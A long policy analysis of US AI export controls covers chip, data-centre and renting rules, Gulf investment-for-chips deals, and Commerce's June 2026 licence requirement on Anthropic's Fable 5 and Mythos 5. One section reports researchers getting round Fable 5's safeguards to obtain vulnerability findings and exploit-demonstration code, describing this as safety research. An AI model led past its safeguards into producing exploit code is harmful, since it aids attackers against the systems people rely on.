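The rule also affects companies that design chips and have other companies make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips. They could drop the presumption if the designer was "approved" or "authorised", or if a trusted company checked the number of transistors. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that designers from D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries who have neither status can no longer use the transistor check.

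BIS added a worldwide licence requirement for factories and packaging companies that transfer a chip in the highest category if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS approves designers individually. To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. Israel is in neither group, so designers headquartered there cannot be authorised, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved.

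If a start-up in Haifa designs an AI chip and has it made in Taiwan, the factory needs a licence before it can deliver the chips, whereas an American competitor with a similar design can qualify as authorised and collect its chips from the same factory without one. The factory might well give its scarce capacity to customers who cause less paperwork. The start-up can ask BIS to approve it or, if investors agree, put its headquarters in the United States. An Israeli design office of an American company probably avoids this problem, because authorised status depends on where the company has its headquarters.

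BIS wants to examine unknown designers because a Chinese company can order chips through a front company in a third country, and the factory sees only the front company. But that gives no specific reason to treat Israeli designers as riskier than Portuguese ones. The difference may simply come from the lists that BIS used. Group A:1 consists of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls that Israel has never joined. The end of the Diffusion Rule's quota freed Israel's buyers, and the difficulty now falls on its designers.

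### Megaspeed and the evidence about renting

BIS controls data centres because a Chinese developer that trains a model on rented H100s in Johor can copy the finished weights to Shanghai, just as if it had owned the chips. If renting is uncontrolled, a ban on shipping chips protects less than it seems to. Renting does have one advantage for Washington, since an operator can cut off a tenant's access, which is impossible once the chips are in Shanghai, but this helps only if somebody is monitoring the tenant.

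The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner that rents out computing power, brought the issue to public attention. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes the company as saying it did "legitimate and lawful business". Latiff and Kok write that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before BIS released the rule, after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 24 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion.

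The allegations concern both renting chips and smuggling them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company connected to Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. If that is all that happened, the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them over a network, which many operators believed to be legal. Malaysian customs officers are checking whether servers imported into Malaysia later left the country, which would be ordinary smuggling. The data-centre control deals with renting and the five-country licence mostly with smuggling, so a finding of smuggling would not by itself show that renting is a large problem.

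BIS gives no figure in its announcement for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An estimate would need the number of chips in each data centre and the share that restricted companies use, which is usually recorded only in private contracts. Investment totals cannot be used to work out that share. Malaysia has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, but the money covers American, Chinese and local tenants, and some of the centres mainly run social media and shopping services. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years went through Southeast Asia. Reported cases are a poor guide to quantity because journalists and investigators look where they have already found something.

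In a year, BIS should have monthly counts of the chips American companies put in the five countries, and details of restricted customers from licence applications and recommender reports. Without a starting figure, though, it will be hard to tell whether Chinese companies are renting less than before or have moved to operators who do not report.

### The first weeks

Most measurements of the rule's effects so far come from share prices, which reflect what investors expected the rule to do. On 17 November, the first trading day after the public could read the rule, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost almost 20%. YTL Power, Nvidia's partner in Malaysia, lost nearly 10%. Singapore's Frencken, which supplies chip-equipment makers, fell 3.9%. Several Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers fell by more than 5% and Alibaba by about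 5%, while SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7%. The Megaspeed scandal, which had been in the news for days, may also have caused some of the fall.

YTL Power fell another 10.4% on 26 November, while the Malaysian market rose by more than 1%. The trigger was a report that Nvidia had told two server makers, Dell and Supermicro, to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) repeats the report and adds that regional cloud executives were complaining that BIS had published no instructions for applying for a licence. According to the law firms, the 90 days to get a licence apply to data centres anywhere that already have large restricted customers, and a new shipment to a Malaysian-owned buyer has needed a licence since 19 November. The article instead says that Malaysian operators in general have 90 days. A supplier equally confused about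 the rule would be safest stopping all shipments.

Evidence on financing is thinner. Hendrichs said banks wait when a borrower cannot tell them when the chips will arrive, and he mentioned Malaysian deals that investors had put on hold. Those delays began before BIS issued the rule, so they may reflect fear of a rule, the Megaspeed affair or something unrelated. His "delays of months" for new projects are a forecast, as is the warning from Charu Chanana, a strategist at the investment bank Saxo, that operators with many Chinese customers could face emptier data centres and lower prices. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told The Straits Times (*'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026) that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". His firm sells advice on Johor property, so he has an interest in reassuring investors, but he also deals with buyers directly.

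Governments have mostly tried to show Washington that they are cooperating. Malaysia's trade ministry instructed the country's investment agency to tell data centres not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies. Its minister had already said that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. In June 2025, by contrast, the ministry said that its strategic trade law did not list AI servers and that data centres could lease to anyone they liked. Malaysian officials also said that investment remained on track because the big American cloud companies are exempt. That is probably true of total investment, but it does not help Malaysian-owned operators.

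Singapore opened talks with the United States about trusted access for its companies. Its case is strong because it already has an export-control law, as does Malaysia. Maria Monica Wihardja of Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA that Thailand has not fully put its own law into effect and that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade rules. BIS considers a country's export controls when it reviews an application, so an Indonesian buyer may start with a weaker case for reasons it cannot change. Wihardja thinks the pressure could make the region more attractive to investors if governments pass better laws. She also says these countries have tried to stay neutral by accepting data centres from both sides, and that Washington now treats this openness as a risk.

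### Whether BIS had the authority

Doubt about the rule's legality comes from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Meanwhile, BIS has used regulation to do much of what the bill would do, and WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

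BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On its face, the rule licenses the sending of hardware rather than renting, and BIS has long restricted hardware according to what the recipient will do with it. A supplier who knows that its servers will train models for a Chinese company is in much the same position as one who knows that its servers will go into a Chinese supercomputer. Agencies also often want a statute to remove doubt, so asking Congress for a clearer power does not prove that an agency lacked it.

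This reply works well for new shipments and less well for chips already installed. An in-country transfer can be a change of use as well as of user, so BIS can say that renting to a new Chinese tenant is a transfer. But under its earlier advice, the tenant received no item. BIS would have to explain why the same rental is now a transfer of the server, and why only above 12 million TPP. The provision for existing customers is the weakest. It requires operators to get a licence to continue a service, but WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift.

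A court may never rule on the control on renting. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions, which leaves a challenger with narrow arguments, such as a claim that BIS plainly exceeded its powers. Even an operator in Bangkok with a good legal argument may drop its Chinese customers without suing, because it has to buy its next chips from a supplier that does not want trouble with BIS. If a court did strike down the control on renting, the five-country licence and the chip-designer rule would probably survive, since both concern the movement of goods.

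## Licences granted in exchange for investment and security commitments

In May 2025, two days after it abandoned the Diffusion Rule's country quotas, the Trump administration announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Gulf monarchy that does business with both Washington and Beijing. The UAE would get large numbers of chips in return for investing in the United States and controlling who used the chips within the UAE. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this approach "compute diplomacy".

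### What the UAE promised

The U.S.-UAE agreement centres on a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which would draw about 1.5 times the power of all Thailand's data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, will build the campus and run it with American partners. The two governments reserved its computing power for big American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to tighten checks on customers.

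Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, a fifth of them for G42, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). An earlier plan had allowed about 100,000 a year. Some American officials thought the United States had received too little for the increase, especially on matters involving China, and that the security conditions lacked detail.

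Accounts of the investment term differ:

- The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes a commitment to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE.
- Bloomberg reported that the UAE would match the value of the chips it received, dollar for dollar.
- Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a dollar for US AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spends on AI construction at home.

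If Abu Dhabi spent $17 billion on a data centre, including $10 billion on chips, it would have to invest $10 billion in return under Bloomberg's version of the commitment and $17 billion under Tom's Hardware's. The White House version has no dollar figure, and because it counts financing, a loan to an American builder might satisfy it.

It is also hard to tell whether the money is new. Two months earlier the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but it did not divide the sum into projects. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, while BIS put it at over $1 trillion in July 2026. Direct investment normally means stakes large enough to influence a company, so the larger figure probably includes smaller shareholdings and bonds. Without an agreed baseline, nobody can tell whether a data centre the UAE finances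 in Texas results from the agreement.

### Chips approved and delivered

The first licences came in October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies operating in the UAE, and none for G42. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip several times as powerful as the H100. That is about a third of the 100,000 a year that the agreement was supposed to give G42.

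The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, a year after the agreement. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) reports the announcement but does not include a quantity. Al Otaiba expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus to start "very soon". In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed that capacity as due in 2026. Separately, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reports that Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, has deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips and is adding an American data centre.

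Each chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. The full campus could hold about 2.5 million chips, which would take five years to deliver at the planned maximum rate.

### The security conditions

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Talal Al Kaissi, the head of G42's cloud company Core42, gave a little more detail, describing an assurance agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments and a "regulated technology environment", the Emirati name for the controls around the chips. He has a commercial interest in making these measures sound strict, and outsiders cannot judge them without seeing the terms.

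The main safeguard may be that American companies, which Washington can hold to account more easily than foreign ones, run most of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and the cloud service. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the UAE's advanced chips. As part of an earlier partnership with Microsoft, G42 had promised to unwind its ties with Huawei, the Chinese technology group.

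Sacks argued that the deal kept China out of the Middle East. Huawei had offered Emirati customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China, with little success. Some of his colleagues thought the same offer showed that Huawei was not much of a threat, because it had so few chips to sell. If they were right, Washington could have asked for stricter terms without losing the customer.

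### The list of approved buyers

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical, biological and missile concerns, to A:5, citing the country's export controls and its help in the American war against Iran. Buyers in A:5 countries normally need no licence for advanced chips, but *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only named buyers. According to Legal 500, the November 2026 rule preserved this arrangement, with a presumption of approval for all other buyers.

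| Buyer in Abu Dhabi | Licence for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agency, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| State-owned company, such as the national oil company | Needed |
| Aleria, or a French cloud company | Needed |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot take delivery for an unlisted company. Other controls still apply under the exemption, including the November rule's limit on renting computing power to Chinese firms.

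A company can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The criteria include the company's compliance record. BIS expected the whole July rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

Under the entry for G42 and Core42, the two must apply again to keep their status if they fail "to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, according to BIS's explanation of the rule. Export-control lawyers and other specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 might only need to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg had earlier reported that G42 held exploratory talks about a majority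 sale. The company says it already has "substantial ties to the United States".

G42 might not secure lasting approval by reorganising as an American company, because it would still depend on BIS to act. The regulation does not mention the two companies' nationality, and their approval expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The approval lasts under nine months, while investors expect a data centre to earn money for many years.

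BIS also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, and gave no reason for naming it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and wanted Lutnick to testify. Without stated criteria, it is difficult to rule out that MGX bought favourable treatment, though the payment does not show that it did.

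### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia made a bargain similar to the UAE's but has received less in return. During the same trip in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced the kingdom's pledge to invest in the United States. Six months later Humain, a Saudi AI company, received approval for up to 35,000 GB300s on the same day as G42. Alper and Nellis of Reuters write that Washington had first required assurances from the Saudi government. But the July 2026 rule did not ease licensing for Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences while G42, for the moment, does not. The UAE's role in the war with Iran may explain part of the difference. Investment alone does not seem to explain it, because both countries pledged hundreds of billions of dollars.

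### The draft rule of March 2026

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department tried to turn these deals into a general policy. It sent a draft rule to other agencies in late February, and on 5 March reporters described its contents. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, which spared 18 close partners, the draft required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, including those to allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions depended on the size of the order:

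- Up to about 1,000 GB300s, buyers would get fast approval or an exemption. To qualify for the exemption, the exporter had to monitor the chips and the buyer had to install software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster.
- Above that, buyers would need authorisation before applying for a licence, and would have to disclose their business activities. Orders of up to 100,000 chips would require assurances from the buyer's government.
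- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could require visits by American export control officials.
- From 200,000 chips, the buyer's country would have to make larger commitments. Reuters described these as investment in American data centres or security guarantees, and Tom's Hardware as investment together with government talks.

The difference between "or" and "together with" would decide whether a country could avoid the investment by offering better security.

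Under the draft, a Warsaw university buying 256 GB300s would have been in the lowest tier, but the ban on linking chips might have ruled out the exemption if the university wanted to train one model across all 32 of its servers. It could buy the chips without a licence under the rules before and after the draft.

Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such a rule could help the government deal with diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he thought the worldwide licence requirement was too broad, and suggested that the administration might want it as leverage over allies. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East and would not return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

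The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* cites a former official as saying that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The November rule contains no investment requirement. Washington can still ask for investment in talks with a single country, but a government preparing for such talks has no published tier or price to refer to.

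### What a matching requirement costs

Tom's Hardware argued that if Washington applied the UAE's terms elsewhere, American AI hardware would become "2X more expensive". That is right about the cash a buyer would need, but it leaves out the return on the investment.

Suppose a company buys 20,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 each, including their share of the servers. The chips cost $1 billion, so it must also put $1 billion into an American data centre. It keeps that stake for ten years, collects a yearly return, and then sells it for what it paid. The real cost is the difference between this return and what the company could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. In today's money,

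extra cost = M × (k − r) × [1 − (1 + k)⁻ᵀ] / k

where M is the matching investment, k the yearly return available elsewhere, r the return on the American investment and T the number of years. With k at 10% and T at 10, the last factor is about 6.14.

| Result of the American investment | Extra cost | Effective rise in chip price |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 10% a year | $0 | 0% |
| Earns 8% a year | $123 million | 12% |
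| Earns 5% a year | $307 million | 31% |
| Earns nothing, but the company recovers its money | $614 million | 61% |
| The company loses everything | $1 billion | 100% |

The price doubles only if the company loses the entire investment. If American data centres do better than the alternatives, the requirement costs nothing, though a company that knew this would probably have invested anyway. If the company must match the whole construction budget instead of the chips, every figure rises in proportion, and the 8% case costs $209 million for a $1.7 billion project.

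The cost to the UAE may be close to zero. At the assumed price, 500,000 chips a year cost $25 billion, and the UAE has pledged to invest an average of $140 billion a year. If it keeps the pledge and puts enough of the money into data centres, it can match every chip without investing more than it has pledged.

Most companies do not have an extra $1 billion to invest. A Polish company that can borrow only $1 billion would have to halve its order to 10,000 chips and put the other $500 million into the United States. It would lose the business it could have done with the other 10,000 chips, which may be worth much more than any figure in the table. The investment also carries political risk, because the US government can freeze assets on its own territory if relations worsen. On the other hand, American workers and local politicians would have an interest in keeping the investor's projects going.

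Matching investment in the United States does not by itself make diversion less likely, since a company can finance a data centre in Ohio and still let unauthorised customers use its chips in Warsaw. Supporters could reply that a country with money at stake in America has more to lose if it is caught cheating. That is plausible for a government, but a smuggler working through a shell company has no such investment to lose.

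### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The administration has also set up two schemes that do not depend on matching investment. One is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create in July 2025. Groups of companies propose a package covering the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. If the government selects a package, its sponsors get priority for federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order still requires them to comply with export controls, so selection does not replace a licence.

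Companies join this programme and sell to foreign governments. The financing is attractive to poorer countries because American public money could help pay for their projects. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, doubts that Washington can deliver this at scale and finds the government's lending bodies difficult to use effectively for the purpose.

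Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, began in December 2025 with a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, covering minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Members say they will reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, protect sensitive technology from countries of concern and look for joint projects. The declaration is a political statement and does not entitle members to chips.

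Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed countries easier treatment by BIS. Singapore and Israel both signed early, yet the November rule made things harder for Singapore's chip buyers and Israel's chip designers. The UAE has done better, but it had a separate agreement. The State Department runs Pax Silica and the Commerce Department grants the licences, so goodwill earned with State does not necessarily help a country get licences from Commerce.

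### What countries without Gulf capital can offer

The UAE could make its bargain quickly because the state controls or influences most of the parties, including the investment funds and the main AI company. A democratic government would have to ask parliament for the money or persuade private investors to provide it. Pension funds, for example, have duties to their members that a trade minister cannot override. Norway, with a large state fund that already invests heavily in the United States, is a rare exception. Portugal would need $10 billion, or roughly 3% of its annual output, to match the price of 200,000 chips at $50,000 each.

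Few small countries would want that many chips, which would need about 400 megawatts of power. Under the March draft, a Portuguese project of 50,000 chips would have needed government assurances but no investment. A small democracy can offer good customs enforcement, data centre inspections and honest reporting about customers as well as a rich one can. These measures directly address the diversion that BIS says it is worried about. Portugal does not have to offer any of this now, because its companies can buy chips without a licence, but Malaysia and Brazil have a reason to.

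In a memo, Stanford FSI suggests that countries could bargain with scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a large market, citing India's data and Brazil's energy as examples. Despite its energy, Brazil is still on the list of countries that need licences. Stanford FSI also warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. It does not identify a clear source of leverage for states without any of these assets.

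Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise in something other countries need. Its best example is the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Few countries have such a company, and building one takes decades. Countries can also buy as a regional group, which could negotiate for all its members and make it harder for Washington to single one out. But each member would be tempted to accept a better private offer, and the American government prefers to deal with countries one at a time.

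Chatham House thinks the UAE aligned itself with Washington from a position of strength, and it advises other countries to get the conditions for suspending access in writing. Al Otaiba said in May that his country was "not hedging" and had chosen American technology, but its leading AI company still has to satisfy BIS again by April.

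## Licensing access to the models themselves

Washington has tried to control AI models as well as the hardware they run on, which it controls through chip licences and investment deals. In 2025 BIS set out to require export licences for the weights of the largest models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of these models. That requirement immediately cut off foreign users, nearly all of whom the 2025 control would not have affected.

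### The 2025 control on model weights

The control, part of the Diffusion Rule, covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot switch it off. BIS added weights to its control list as entry 4E091 and required a licence to send those of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), BIS would presume denial on every application.

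The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control model weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. It reasoned that a model's basic design and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out, whereas training new weights takes a large cluster of advanced chips.

The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. If a training run achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed, which is an assumption, one chip would need

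10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 8,000 years. The 50,000 H100s in a middle-group country's ordinary quota would need about two months. BIS noted that leading developers were multiplying the computing power behind their largest models every year, so a fixed threshold would have caught more models as time went on.

The law firm King & Spalding lists two exclusions: closed models below the threshold, and all open-weight models, which anyone may download. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can contain a file after its publication. Licensing open-weight models would therefore achieve little. But an American developer would have needed a licence to put a closed model's weights on a server in Warsaw, and could have posted the same file publicly without one. Developers were unlikely to give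 away their most valuable products to avoid licensing. The exclusion mattered more to foreign buyers, who could run open-weight models in their own countries without US approval.

BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to model weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule* reproduces the text, which reuses the wording of the chip rules and treats the weights as the product of a "plant". An Indian developer that trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send its own weights to a customer in Kenya.

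Foreign users could still have queried the models over the internet. BIS accepted that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. King & Spalding mentions a licence exception for the controlled weights.

No developer ever had to comply with the weights control. It was among the requirements BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed both the 4E091 entry and the matching foreign direct product rule. By then the Commerce Department had controlled two models without using either the entry or the product rule.

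### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The three agencies would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

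Developers of covered models could then choose to give the government access for 30 days before deployment. Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the final text expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

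Keeping the test secret avoids showing attackers which abilities worry the government most, but it also leaves foreign customers guessing. The 10²⁶ threshold was crude, but a company in Warsaw could have asked a developer whether a model was above it. Under the order, the company cannot know whether the model it plans to build on is close to the limit, and the developer may not be free to tell it.

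The 60 days would have run until 1 August. Commerce imposed a licence requirement after ten.

### The letter of 12 June

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

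At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, or letting any foreign person use one. Foreign persons included people in allied states, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

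Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the requirement depended on who the user was, not where they were. An American on holiday in Lisbon could lawfully have used Fable 5, but a Portuguese engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa could not. Customer accounts do not normally record citizenship. When another firm builds a product on the model, Anthropic receives requests from that firm and may know nothing about the product's users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

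Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did give American customers a reason to object to a measure aimed at foreigners. But a company that faces criminal penalties and cannot verify its users' nationality has enough reason to shut off access for everyone, even without a political motive.

### What set it off

Reporters who saw copies of the letter described it differently. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details. Reuters, in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. These accounts can be consistent if Lutnick named the risk he must cite to use his legal authority but gave no evidence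 for it.

The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, whose concerns reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The seriousness of these findings is disputed.

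Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests of the findings, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. If so, foreign attackers could get elsewhere whatever the licence requirement denied them. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

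In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) writes that a security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research, not a bypass. He also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group could reverse-engineer the model or distil it (train another model on its answers). Anthropic says the government never raised this.

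The letter covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is weak evidence about Commerce's reasons for issuing it. A way around Fable 5's safeguards adds little to the risk from Mythos 5, whose users are already allowed to do more. If the Amazon report had been the only concern, Commerce could have restricted Fable 5 alone. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials also feared theft or distrusted some of the people with access. But officials acting in a hurry on a Friday might equally have named both models because they share an underlying system.

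### The exemption and the lifting of controls

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, and for their and Anthropic's foreign employees. He had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use the model. Anthropic described the group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted was the weaker of the two models.

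For a few days, selected users could therefore use the more dangerous model while nobody could use the safer one. This made some sense because Commerce could check a short list of organisations but not the general public. Under this arrangement, foreigners' access depended on their employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at an American power company on the list could use Mythos 5, but a French engineer doing the same job at a French power company could not.

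Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic lists four:

- giving designated government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
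- investigating serious bypasses and misuse quickly and telling the government about them;
- providing staff and computing power for joint security research;
- working with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic describes these commitments as its own and as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it is unclear which of them Commerce required. All four are made to the United States. Governments such as Britain's and Poland's, whose citizens lost access to the model, gained no right to test it or to be told about bypasses, though Anthropic hopes the arrangement could become a template for coordination between countries.

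Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view fairly, CAISI disagreed with another part of the department, which had thought the safeguards too weak for foreign users.

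Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### Whether answering a query is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

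Both grounds have problems. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked for the evidence of the military intelligence risk, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

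The second ground concerns a handful of countries, but Commerce applied it to everyone who is not American. Mayer Brown considers this unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a control limited to Russia would miss a Russian intelligence officer who hides his identity and opens an account through a company in Oslo or Dubai. BIS used the same reasoning when it extended its chip controls to countries where restricted buyers might obtain chips. But the argument would also justify requiring a licence worldwide for anything useful to an intelligence service.

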